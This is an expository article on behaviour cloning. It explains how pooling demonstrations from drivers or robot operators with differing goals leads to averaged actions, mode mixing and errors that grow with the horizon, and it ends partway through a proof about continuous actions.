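# Behaviour cloning and its limits when demonstrators pursue several objectives

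## Cloning behaviour from demonstrations that serve several goals

Behaviour cloning teaches a program to act by having it copy recorded behaviour. A person drives a car, guides a robot arm or flies a simulated aircraft while a computer logs each situation and the person's action. A learning algorithm then fits a rule that predicts the action from the situation. The method is attractive mainly because nobody has to write down what good driving consists of. It is the simplest form of imitation learning because it needs no trial and error and no score for good behaviour, only supervised learning, which is also used to teach programs to label photographs.

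Behaviour cloning treats each recorded action as the only right response to its situation. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) note in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that many imitation methods implicitly assume a single expert. But according to Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, the data used to train robots and fine-tune language models typically come from many operators, each with their own, often unstated, balance of aims.

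### The terms, at a junction

Suppose many drivers come down a street that ends in a junction, and there is a fallen branch in the middle of the road a little way before the junction. In each car, a camera behind the windscreen takes ten frames a second, and a logger stores what the driver does at each frame.

An *observation* is what the learning program receives as input at one moment, here the camera frame and perhaps the car's speed. It usually omits part of the full state of the world, such as the cyclist hidden behind the hedge. An *action* is what the driver does at that moment, given as a steering angle and an acceleration. A *policy*, written π(a | o), is a rule that gives, for every observation, either an action or a probability for each possible action. The *demonstrator* is the person or program that produced the recorded behaviour. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation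 Learning* (Santana, 2025) includes scripted controllers and already trained policies. A *demonstration* is one recorded drive, a sequence of observations and actions in order, and its *horizon* is the number of decisions in it. A thirty-second approach at ten frames a second has a horizon of 300.

In a *rollout*, the learned policy controls the car. Each steering command affects what the camera records next, so the policy's inputs depend on its own earlier actions instead of a driver's.

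### The procedure and its two losses

Santana describes how to train the policy without moving the car. The procedure combines all the demonstrations into one set of observation–action pairs, shuffles them, and splits them into small batches. For each batch, it computes a *loss*, a number for how badly the policy's outputs match the demonstrated actions, and adjusts the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over the whole set until the loss stops falling.

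Flattening the demonstrations into one shuffled set of pairs removes the record of which driver and which trip each pair came from. An engineer could easily keep that information in an extra column, but the standard procedure would not use it. The result is *pooled cloning*, in which a single policy is trained on all the drivers' data.

For continuous actions such as steering angles, the usual loss is squared error. The policy outputs a single action f(o), and the loss is (a − f(o))², where a is what the driver did. If the driver steered 20 degrees, the loss is 25 when the policy outputs 15 and 225 when it outputs 5. Osa and colleagues show that minimising squared error is the same as maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that makes the data most probable, on the assumption that the demonstrator's action equals f(o) plus Gaussian noise. This means assuming that there is one correct angle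 for each observation and that drivers vary around it in a bell curve.

For a choice among separate options (left, right, straight on), the usual loss is log-loss, −ln π(a | o), the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the driver's action. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The formula again comes from maximum likelihood. If the observation-action pairs are treated as independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the minus sign makes it a quantity to minimise. Santana concedes that independence is assumed for convenience, since consecutive moments of one drive plainly depend on each other.

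Log-loss reduces to squared error when the policy's distribution is a bell curve of fixed width. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the policy's distribution over actions should have one peak or be able to have several, which matters a good deal when half the drivers turn left. Both losses are computed only on observations that the demonstrators produced, without a rollout of the policy.

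### Why two drivers do different things in the same view

In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) trained driving policies from camera images. They write the hidden assumption of cloning as a = E(o), where the function E maps the observation o to the demonstrator's action a. This is roughly true for keeping to a lane, but it fails at a junction because the camera frame does not contain the destination. The equation has to be a = E(o, h), where h stands for whatever else influenced the driver and can include quite different things.

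Most obviously, demonstrations serve several goals when different demonstrators want different things. At a junction, one driver turns left to go home and another turns right to go to work. Each driver is consistent, and their actions conflict only when someone pools their records. Drivers may also share a destination but have different priorities on the way, so that one squeezes past a fallen branch at speed while the other slows to a crawl. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) describes this as a central difficulty with remotely operated robots, because operators have their own preferences and a single observation may therefore have several valid actions.

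A single demonstrator can produce the same conflict by changing goal between episodes. The driver who turns left to the school on weekdays turns right to the shops on Saturday. A demonstrator can also keep the same objectives but weigh them differently. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe a traveller whose usual balance of time, cost, comfort and reliability changes before an important meeting or when travelling with a companion. Labelling the data by demonstrator would not help in these cases, since the demonstrator is the same.

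Some demonstrators trade off several aims in every action, as drivers do when they weigh time against clearance in steering round a branch. This is harmless by itself. If the weights stay fixed, the driver can be modelled as having a single blended aim, and Osa and colleagues note that the best policy for a fixed aim of that kind is commonly deterministic, giving the same action in the same situation. Conflicting data come from variation in the weights across drivers or trips, and the number of aims hardly matters. An exception arises when the driver's choice depends on earlier events that the current frame doesn't show. For example, a driver determined to finish a particular trip in twenty minutes will take the junction harder after ten minutes stuck behind a tractor that is now out of view.

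Two other causes produce the same patterns in the data even when demonstrators share the same objectives. One is style. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) separates variation that comes from the task, such as different goals carried out in arbitrary order, from variation among demonstrators who reach the same goal by different paths. Two drivers with the same destination and the same regard for safety may pass the branch on opposite sides out of habit, and either side is fine as long as the policy picks one.

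The other is information that the recording lacks. For example, a driver brakes because of a siren, but the camera doesn't record sound. Osa and colleagues describe a robot that learns to make a detour when nothing is there, because the person demonstrating the motion was going around an obstacle that the robot's sensors did not register. This is a worse problem than a difference in style. Passing the branch on either side is fine, but when an ambulance is coming through, only one of the two recorded actions is right.

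Once the drives are flattened into shuffled observation-action pairs, all of these cases look alike, with nearly identical frames followed by different actions. The literature calls each cluster of valid actions a *mode* and such data *multimodal*. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) defines the difficulty as one observation that admits several valid actions. This definition leaves out the cause, which is reasonable for studying what a policy can represent but unhelpful for deciding what to do about the ambiguity. Recording the destination would explain the left and right turns, and a microphone would explain the braking, while the habit of passing on one side needs no extra information. Whole drives contain more clues than single pairs, because a destination normally lasts for the entire trip and a siren does not, but flattening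 discards those clues.

### Speed, safety and the Pareto front

Demonstrators can differ by degrees in how much they emphasise each objective, and multi-objective decision theory provides terms for describing these differences. The ordinary model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process, scores each step with a single number, the reward. The multi-objective version uses a vector with one entry per objective, such as r = (speed, safety). Sheebaelhamd and colleagues define the return of a policy π as the expected discounted sum of these vectors over a run, which is also a vector, J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(xₜ, aₜ)]. Here xₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

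Returns that are single numbers can always be ranked, but *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that vector-valued returns give only a partial ordering of policies. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard definitions: the *Pareto set* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, and the *Pareto front* is the set of their returns.

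| Way of driving | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 3 |
| Brisk | 8 | 4.5 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 |
| Cautious | 4 | 9 |
| Careless | 6 | 4 |

If these five are the only options, careless driving is a mistake by anyone's standards, because balanced driving does better on both objectives. The other four are on the front, and the choice among them depends on what the driver values.

The simplest model of what a driver values is a weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety. With these scores, fast driving scores highest overall when w is above two thirds, cautious driving when it is below 0.4, and balanced driving in between. Two drivers with weights of 0.45 and 0.65 therefore drive identically, while a third at 0.70 drives differently from the one at 0.65. Hayes and colleagues warn designers who set such weights that the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear, so that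 doubling the reward for power output, for example, need not double the power. The difference between two people's demonstrations is thus a poor measure of the difference between their values.

No weighting of speed and safety makes brisk driving the best choice, although nothing in the table dominates it. A driver who tossed a coin before each trip to choose between fast and balanced driving would average 8 on speed and 5 on safety, which is better than brisk driving. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues work in a setting where policies may randomise and only average returns count. The achievable returns in that setting form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, and brisk driving would fall inside it rather than on the Pareto front. Whether averages are the right measure depends on the driver. Hayes and colleagues distinguish a traveller who wants a good balance over many journeys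 from one who wants it on every journey. A driver with a nervous passenger may want it on every journey, and tossing a coin would not provide that. Such a demonstrator can sensibly choose brisk driving, even though no set of fixed weights explains the choice.

The theory usually assumes that demonstrators are on the Pareto front. This is an idealisation, because people also overshoot turns and hesitate, as Santana points out, so some apparently unusual preferences will be clumsiness.

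### Where the method came from

Most histories begin with *ALVINN* (1988), in which Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University using a camera and a laser range finder. The van followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. The network learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the curve that would bring the van back to the middle of the road, although later accounts often describe it as copying a human driver. Pomerleau introduced a human driver in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), using the live camera image as input and the person's current steering as the target. About five minutes of driving at four miles per hour was enough to train the network, which could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

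The name arose elsewhere, among researchers who wanted readable rules for skills that people cannot put into words. *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples* applies the term "behavioural cloning" to work by Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie in 1990 and describes its two stages, logging an operator at work and then having a learning program construct control rules from the log. In the best-known case, *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) had three pilots fly a simulated Cessna thirty times through the same flight plan. They used an induction program to turn the logs into a decision tree, converted the tree into autopilot code, and ran the code in the simulator to see whether it could fly the plan. Because the plan was fixed, the pilots all had the same destination and differed mostly in how they liked to fly.

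Pomerleau had already encountered both of the problems that researchers have studied since. At a fork, the 1988 network could output two widely different directions, one per branch, and the steering often oscillated between them. Each training image had a single correct direction, so the ambiguity came from the scene, but human drivers who choose different branches also introduce it into the training data, which creates *conflicting targets*. Pomerleau also warned that a network trained on live driving needs to see more than accurate driving, because it has to learn how to return to the road centre after a mistake. Without such examples, a policy is vulnerable to *growing errors*. The two problems can be hard to tell apart because either can make the vehicle leave the road, and it is not obvious which contributes more. Datres and colleagues found only limited conflict between targets in the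 standard simulated robot benchmarks, where a policy that outputs one action per observation remains competitive.

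## How one action per observation averages conflicting goals

Suppose the fallen branch lies in the exact middle of the road, with room to pass on either side. Half the drivers steer left, recorded as −1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. Nobody steers straight ahead (0), because that leads into the branch. A policy that outputs one action per observation and minimises squared error will still steer 0.

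### Squared error and the mean

This follows from a short calculation, which Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, sets out for regression in general. Fix one observation o. Let A be the action that a randomly picked driver took there, and let c be the single action that the policy outputs. The expected loss is

E[(A − c)² | o] = E[A² | o] − 2c E[A | o] + c².

Its derivative with respect to c is 2c − 2E[A | o], which is zero at c = E[A | o]. The second derivative is 2, so this is the only minimum. The best single output is the *conditional mean*, the average of the demonstrated actions at that observation. A policy that can set its output separately for every observation minimizes the total loss by outputting this average at each one.

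At the branch, the expected loss for steering c is ½(−1 − c)² + ½(1 − c)² = 1 + c². Steering fully left or fully right, as every driver did, gives a loss of 2, while steering straight into the branch (c = 0) gives a loss of 1. An engineer who watched only the loss would therefore miss the problem.

When the drivers split unevenly, the average shifts toward the majority but still matches neither group. If 70 per cent steer right (+1) and 30 per cent steer left (−1), the mean is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The clone swerves right, but less than half as far as the drivers who steered right. Whether it clears the branch depends on the branch's width, and the data contain no drive with a swerve that small.

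Averaging causes the same problem for robot arms. *Transformers for One-Shot Visual Imitation* (Dasari and Gupta, 2020) describes a gripper that has to lift a cup by its handle from above. Turning the gripper by 90 or −90 degrees works, but the average of the two is no turn, which makes the gripper close on top of the handle. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a regression policy pushed a block straight into an obstacle after training on 100 demonstrations, half passing the obstacle on one side and half on the other.

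Letting the policy output a bell curve and sampling from it does not help much. Bishop (1994) points out in *Mixture Density Networks* that a least-squares fit cannot distinguish a bell curve from any other distribution with the same mean and variance. The bell curve that fits the even split has mean 0 and variance 1, so its peak is at the branch, and about 38 per cent of its samples fall within half a unit of 0.

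### Why more data does not help

Bishop also splits the expected squared error into two parts. In the notation used here,

E[(A − f(o))²] = E[(f(o) − E[A | o])²] + E[Var(A | o)].

The first part measures how far the policy is from the conditional mean, and more data and a more flexible network can shrink it towards zero. The second part is the spread of the demonstrators' actions around their average. Training can't change it because it doesn't contain f. At a junction, much of this spread comes from demonstrators heading to different places, although Berzal attributes it to inherent noise in the data.

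More data can make the problem worse. With 100 drives past the branch, chance typically leaves the average action about 0.1 away from zero. With 10,000 drives the typical gap is 0.01, so a clone trained on the larger dataset steers more directly at the branch.

Adding the missing input does help. If g is the driver's goal, the spread at one observation divides into the spread among drivers with the same goal and the spread between the averages for different goals:

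Var(A | o) = E[Var(A | o, g) | o] + Var(E[A | o, g] | o).

A policy that receives the goal g as an input no longer has to average over the second term. If everyone going home turns left and everyone going to work turns right, that term is the only nonzero one. Codevilla and colleagues add a variable h to the observation to explain a driver's action, and g is one part of h.

### Absolute error and the median

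Some current robot policies minimise absolute error, |a − f(o)|, instead. *LEEVLA* (2026), a robot model that works from camera images and language, does so to filter noise out of the demonstrations. Raising the output c slightly increases the loss for every demonstrated action below c and decreases it for every action above c. If F(c) is the share of actions at or below c, the slope of the expected loss is F(c) − (1 − F(c)) = 2F(c) − 1. The slope is zero when F(c) = ½, so c is the *median* action.

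With the 70/30 split, the median is +1, a real action that clears the branch, so absolute error beats squared error on this example. But with the even split, the distances from any c between −1 and +1 to the two actions add up to 2, so the loss is the same throughout that range. *Predicting Conditional Quantiles via Reduction to Classification* (2012) uses this flat stretch to prove the general result, pairing off actions on either side of the median, and notes that the median need not be unique. Because the loss is flat, it does not push the output away from 0. Where the output ends up depends on accidents such as the network's starting parameters and its fit to neighbouring frames.

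When there are more than two choices, the median can also be the least popular option. If 40 per cent of drivers at a crossroads turn left, 20 per cent go straight on and 40 per cent turn right, the median is straight on. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tests absolute error on demonstrations that follow one consistent strategy per task, and acknowledges that the method may struggle where several actions are valid.

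### Log-loss and the mixing of goals

The policy stops averaging angles if it chooses among separate options. Let p(a) be the share of drivers who took action a at some observation, and q(a) the probability the policy gives to a. The expected log-loss is −Σ p(a) ln q(a). Setting the derivative to zero, under the constraint that the q(a) add up to 1, makes q(a) proportional to p(a), and therefore equal to it because the p(a) also add up to 1. At the branch, the policy gives left and right a probability of ½ each and straight on 0.

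In a sense this is still averaging. Bishop shows that log-loss, like squared error, leads to the conditional average of the training targets. Here the target for each option is 1 if the driver chose it and 0 otherwise, so the average is a frequency. This is a sensible average, unlike that of steering angles on opposite sides of a branch. In practice, however, actions often have several parts, and *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) warns that dividing them into bins can separate parts that belong together. A policy that samples steering and acceleration independently could combine one driver's swerve with another's burst of speed.

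The larger difficulty is that the policy mixes the demonstrators afresh at every step. If π_g is the behaviour of drivers with goal g, pooled cloning learns

π(a | o) = Σ_g P(g | o) π_g(a | o),

where P(g | o) is the share of that observation's data that comes from drivers with goal g. Suppose two demonstrators drive the same road, which has five places where a driver can hurry or hold back, such as a narrow bridge or an amber light. One always hurries and the other always holds back. Both pass all five places, and the view at each doesn't show what the driver did at the earlier ones. A clone without memory tosses a fair coin at each place. It hurries at all five with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 and holds back at all five with the same probability. It therefore follows a single goal throughout with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, and in the other fifteen runs out of sixteen it drives like neither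 demonstrator.

*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) proves that an idealised clone nonetheless reproduces the demonstrators' distribution of states and actions at each step. The proof extends to the distribution of whole runs when the demonstrators' memory reaches no further back than the recent observations the policy receives. Human demonstrators seldom meet that condition if the policy sees only the current frame. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) observes that they inevitably draw on earlier actions and unrecorded preferences.

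How much the mixing matters depends on the decisions. A driver who hurries over the bridge and waits at the amber light may annoy a passenger without endangering anyone. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, however, argue that a clone that is fast in some states and cautious in others optimises no coherent preference over speed and safety. They prove that pooling demonstrations can leave a policy well short of the Pareto front even with unlimited data.

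Mixing is more dangerous within a single manoeuvre. Suppose a demonstrator picks −1 or +1 once, with equal probability, and repeats it at every step. A memoryless clone picks again at each step, so it takes a random walk. After 25 steps the demonstrator is 25 units to one side, while the clone is typically about 5 units from where it began. Similarly, if a car approaching the branch samples a side ten times a second, it follows roughly the same path as under squared error, but with more jerking of the wheel. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this jitter in a task where a robot can go round a T-shaped block on either side, and a policy that chose among discrete action clusters failed to commit to a side.

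### Taking the most common action

One remedy is to always output the most probable action instead of sampling. *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches* (2019), written for particle physicists, derives this rule from the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for any wrong answer, however close, and 0 for the right one. With either the even split or the 70/30 split, the car then makes a full turn to one side and clears the branch.

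Continuous actions need a more complex method, because demonstrators rarely repeat an action exactly. *ABC* (Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to tell demonstrated actions from other actions, and adjusts the policy towards the actions it rates as most like a demonstration. An action between two clusters of demonstrated actions gets a low rating because no demonstrator took it. The paper tests this on a simulated point that had to travel from one corner to either of two targets, with a forbidden square in the middle and 1,000 demonstrations for each target. Ordinary cloning received a reward of 758 when trained on one target's data and 779 on the other's, but 0.22 on the two sets combined. The new method received 758 on the combined set.

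The price is everything the minority did. If 30 per cent of drivers turn left at the junction, the clone never turns left, which is no use to a passenger who lives there. Nor can the clone fall back on the discarded option when it needs to. Datres and colleagues give the case of a robot arm that can reach the same point with its joints in quite different positions, where keeping only one arrangement removes the alternative needed when an obstacle or a joint limit rules out the first. Rare but essential actions fare worst. If 2 per cent of drivers brake at a given view because of a siren that the log lacks, a clone that takes the most common action never brakes there. (Sampling would make it brake in 2 per cent of cases, with or without a siren.)

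If two goals stay in constant proportions, choosing the most common action follows the majority's goal throughout. But the proportions seldom stay constant, partly because drivers who spend longer on a stretch of road contribute more frames to the training set. Suppose the action is a target speed, the policy sees only the camera frame, and 60 drivers pass the branch at 30 miles per hour while 40 slow down to 10. When the cautious drivers first decide to slow down, everyone is still travelling at the same speed, so the target speed is 30 in 60 per cent of the frames. Beside the branch, the cautious drivers take three times as long, so they supply 120 frames for every 60 from the fast drivers, and the most common action becomes 10. The clone therefore arrives at 30 and brakes hard beside the branch, which no driver in either group did.

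A rule that picks the option that looks best at each step can also switch back and forth between options as the view changes. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, tested an unlearned rule that always headed for the gap between obstacles nearest to the goal. In one simulated run, it switched gaps 42 times in 108 steps and then hit an obstacle. On the same map, a learned policy that chose the most probable gap given its previous choice switched 8 times and reached the goal in 103 steps.

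### When a single action is enough

A policy with one action per observation can still work well when all the demonstrators weigh their aims in the same fixed way and the observation contains everything relevant to the decision, because there is then normally one right action to copy. In the polytope of achievable returns that Sheebaelhamd and colleagues describe, every corner is a deterministic policy, and a weighted sum of the objectives always reaches its maximum at some corner. There is more than one right action only when options tie, as with the branch in the exact middle of the road. Lane following has few such ties, and Codevilla and colleagues attribute the success of cloning there to the view fully explaining the driver's action. More data does help when the view is this informative.

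The average may also be a good action. If two drivers take a bend at 9 and 11 degrees of steering, the clone takes it at 10, probably more smoothly than either. When the acceptable actions form one unbroken range, every average of them lies inside it, and averaging also cancels the demonstrators' wobbles. Hudson and colleagues accept that the mean is good enough in many cases. It fails when the range has a gap, as it does at the branch and at the cup handle.

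Finally, the observation may reveal the driver's goal. Drivers who intend to turn left move into the left-hand lane well before the junction, and a camera can see which lane the car is in. If 95 per cent of the cars in that lane turn left, the mean action there is −0.9, close to a proper turn. The goals then conflict only in the few frames before the lanes divide. During a rollout, even a slight drift to the left at that point produces views recorded mostly by left-turning drivers, so the policy steers further left and the car may settle into the lane without being given a goal. Whether it gets there in time depends on what the policy does between the two streams of traffic, where the log has few or no frames.

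## How small errors grow over a run

A log of good driving has few or no frames from positions that good drivers avoid, such as the gap between two streams of traffic. If all the drivers stay within half a metre of the lane's centre, and a clone steers one degree too far right for a couple of seconds, its camera records the verge at an angle that no frame in the log shows. The clone's next command is then less reliable, and the car may drift further.

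*Covariate shift* is the difference between the observations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). When a program labels photographs, its label for one doesn't affect which comes next, so its error rate on held-out photographs is a fair forecast of its error rate in use. A driving clone's actions do affect what it sees next, so held-out frames from the drivers' log only show how often it would be wrong while somebody else drove. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon.

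### The quadratic bound

Suppose a single deterministic demonstrator chooses from a discrete set of actions at each of H steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let εₜ be the probability that the clone would choose a different action from the demonstrator at step t of a drive by the demonstrator, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the H steps.

Now the clone drives. Until its first mistake it has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar places, and the probability that its first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. After that the data guarantee nothing. At worst the clone earns no reward from step t onwards, which costs it H − t + 1. Writing J(π*) for the demonstrator's expected total reward and J(π̂) for the clone's,

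J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Σₜ εₜ (H − t + 1) ≤ H Σₜ εₜ = εH².

One factor of H counts the chances to make a mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

Suppose the clone errs with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps. The probability that it has erred by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which reaches about 63 per cent by step 100. If it never recovers, it loses every step from its first error onward. Summing the probability over all 100 steps gives an average loss of about 37 steps. If it corrects every error at once, it loses about 1 step on average.

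The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. At 0.001 per step, a clone that never recovers loses about 4.9 steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, nearly four times as many. The bound is often loose, and at an error rate of 0.01 it allows a loss of all 100 steps. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that Ross and Bagnell also gave a three-state example in which the loss does grow quadratically.

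How fast errors grow depends heavily on how easily the demonstrator could recover from a mistake. Foster and colleagues measure this with a *recoverability* parameter μ, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. It is small on a wide, empty road and close to H beside a cliff. When μ is small, interactive methods such as DAgger, which ask the demonstrator what to do in situations the clone has reached, reduce the growth from quadratic to linear. In the classical analysis, plain cloning's errors still grow quadratically when μ is small, because the clone may never have seen an example of the demonstrator steering back from the verge.

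### Counting whole drives instead of steps

The quadratic bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster and colleagues instead started from the number of demonstrations and reached a more favourable result.

The idea is simplest when the demonstrator is deterministic and the engineer searches a set of deterministic policies that includes the demonstrator's. Suppose she finds one that matches every action in 1,000 recorded drives. A policy that differs from the demonstrator somewhere in 5 per cent of drives would match 1,000 random drives with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁻²³, so she would have to search an enormous number of policies to find one by luck. This calculation doesn't depend on the length of the drives.

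The next step removes covariate shift from the argument. The clone's drive and the demonstrator's are the same until they first disagree, so the share of drives containing a disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving. If the clone would disagree with the demonstrator in 1 per cent of the demonstrator's drives, it also does so in 1 per cent of its own. In each of those drives it loses at most R, the largest possible total reward.

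An average error rate of 0.01 per step could mean that 1 per cent of drives are wrong throughout, or that 63 per cent of drives contain a mistake somewhere. The older derivation has to allow for the second case, but a good fit to enough whole drives rules it out.

Log-loss extends the argument to policies that output probabilities. Added up over a drive, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the whole sequence of actions, so minimising it fits the distribution of entire runs. Foster and colleagues measure the fit by the squared Hellinger distance,

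D² = Σ_τ (√p(τ) − √q(τ))²,

where p(τ) and q(τ) are the probabilities of run τ under the demonstrator and the clone. It is 0 when the two distributions agree and 2 when they have no run in common. With n demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's, D² is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. For a deterministic demonstrator, the *regret* J(π*) − J(π̂) is then at most 4R·D². Log-loss also copes better with imperfect training. A policy chosen by counting mismatched actions can lose the guarantee once it misfits a few steps, while under log-loss the guarantee weakens only gradually.

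Neither formula contains H, but R and |Π| can both grow with it. R equals H if every step earns up to 1 (*dense rewards*), but stays at 1 however long the drive if the only reward is 1 for arriving. The number of candidate policies, |Π|, grows with H if each step has its own rule, but not if all steps share one set of parameters, as in a network that processes every frame the same way. Nearly all practical systems share parameters. The table shows how the number of demonstrations that log-loss cloning needs to reach a fixed regret grows with H in the worst case.

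| Demonstrator and policy | Total reward bounded | Dense rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, shared parameters | No growth with H | Linear |
| Deterministic, separate rule per step | Linear | Quadratic |
| Stochastic, shared parameters | No growth with H | Quadratic |

The experiments in the same paper mostly support this. Foster and colleagues cloned trained networks at horizons from 50 to 500 steps, scaling the rewards so that the total stayed bounded. The horizon made little difference to regret for a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, where longer runs lowered regret, perhaps because each one contains more data. Regret did grow with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, but longer strings also require a more complex policy. Every clone copied a single network of the same design as itself, which is about as favourable as cloning gets and rather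 unlike learning from a log of forty human drivers.

The theory assumes that the clone can represent the demonstrator's policy. A clone with only a camera cannot represent the policy of a driver who reacts to sirens. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that when this assumption fails, the performance of a model trained with log-loss can again deteriorate with the horizon. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found strong horizon dependence for cloning in its experiments, and suggests that this kind of mismatch may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of data.

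### When the demonstrator is a crowd

Pooling the records of two deterministic drivers with different goals makes them look like one stochastic driver, which moves pooled cloning to the bottom row of the table.

Suppose half the drivers take the motorway and earn 1 at every step, while the other half take a back road and earn 0. The clone copies both kinds of driving perfectly and only has to learn the share of drivers who choose the motorway. With n drives, its estimate of that share is typically off by 1/(2√n), so over a horizon of H steps its expected total reward is typically off by H/(2√n). Getting within 1 of the drivers' average total reward therefore takes about H²/4 drives, which is 2,500 for a horizon of 100 and 10,000 for a horizon of 200.

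Foster and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. When rewards are dense, there are stochastic demonstrators for whom no method does better, even if there are only two candidate policies and the learner can query the demonstrator. The leading term of their upper bound is proportional to √(σ² ln|Π| / n), where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices alter the expected total reward. In the motorway example, σ² is (H/2)². If drivers pass the fallen branch on either side and both sides are equally good, that choice adds nothing to σ². Copying demonstrators therefore takes more demonstrations when their choices affect the reward than when they differ only in style.

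Regret is an odd measure in this setting, though, because it compares the clone's score with the pool's average on a single reward function. If the drivers wanted different things, none of them may have been aiming for that average, and a clone with zero regret could still disappoint them all.

A second difficulty is that the pool may not behave like any policy the clone can represent. On the motorway, the clone can stay consistent because the camera shows which road the car is on. In the earlier example of five places where a driver either hurries or holds back, the view did not show which of the two the driver had been doing. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) shows that choosing one of several policies at the start of a run and keeping to it need not be equivalent to any single policy that draws its actions afresh in each state. In the example, the drivers produce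 two kinds of run with probability ½ each, while the memoryless clone produces 32 kinds with probability 1/32 each. The squared Hellinger distance between these distributions is 1.5 out of a maximum of 2, and no amount of data reduces it. The clone's average score suffers only if the reward depends on consistency across the five places.

*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) proves that when demonstrators have memory, reproducing their distribution of runs can take a number of demonstrations exponential in the horizon. The proof uses a demonstrator whose last action may depend on everything that happened before it. Drivers who each hold one of a few fixed goals are much easier to imitate, because the goal is all there is to remember.

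An engineer who wants only one of the goals might treat drivers with other goals as noise. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied a demonstrator who slips at random with probability η at each step, and a clone that must perform as well as the demonstrator would without slips. The number of recorded runs required grows roughly as (1 − η)⁻ᴴ, where H is the number of steps in a run. With a 5 per cent chance of a slip at each step, fewer than 1 in 150 runs of 100 steps are free of slips. Drivers with another goal contaminate the log less severely because each keeps the same goal for the whole trip. If 30 per cent of drivers are going to the school, 30 per cent of the drives serve that goal from start to finish, however long they are. Flattening the log into shuffled pairs loses this advantage.

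### When actions are continuous

So far a mistake has meant any action that differs from the demonstrator's. By that standard, a clone that steers 19.98 degrees where the driver steered 20 is wrong, and such mistakes will occur at practically every step of every drive. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner can estimate a gradually changing function to within about 1/n from n noiseless examples, yet still have an expected rate of exact mismatches of 100 per cent. The bounds of Foster and colleagues remain true for such a clone but guarantee nothing, because every drive contains a disagreement. How well the clone drives depends on whether an error of 0.02 degrees stays small as the drive continues.

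A clone's error can grow exponentially, even in a system that looks very stable. Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems that are *exponentially stable*, meaning that the effect of a small disturbance shrinks by at least a constant factor each step. They require this both when nobody is controlling the system and when the demonstrator is. They restrict the clone to policies they call simple: the average output changes smoothly with the current state, the policy has no memory, and any random noise has the same distribution in every state. An ordinary regression policy with a smooth network fits this description.

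They then construct problems where the best achievable error on the demonstrator's own states is of order εₙ, but a simple clone's error in a rollout is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ εₙ, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. This lower bound holds for every method that learns from demonstrations alone and returns a simple policy, including methods that know the costs.

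The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. We can think of the state as having a lengthwise part and a sideways part. In the region where the two systems differ, the demonstrator never deviates sideways, so the demonstrations contain no sideways corrections. The clone deviates slightly because it has learned another part of the task imperfectly. Let a be the strength of its response to a sideways deviation. With one setting of the construction, a clone that copies the demonstrated lengthwise behaviour multiplies the deviation at each step by 1.25 + a in one system and by −0.94 + a in the other.

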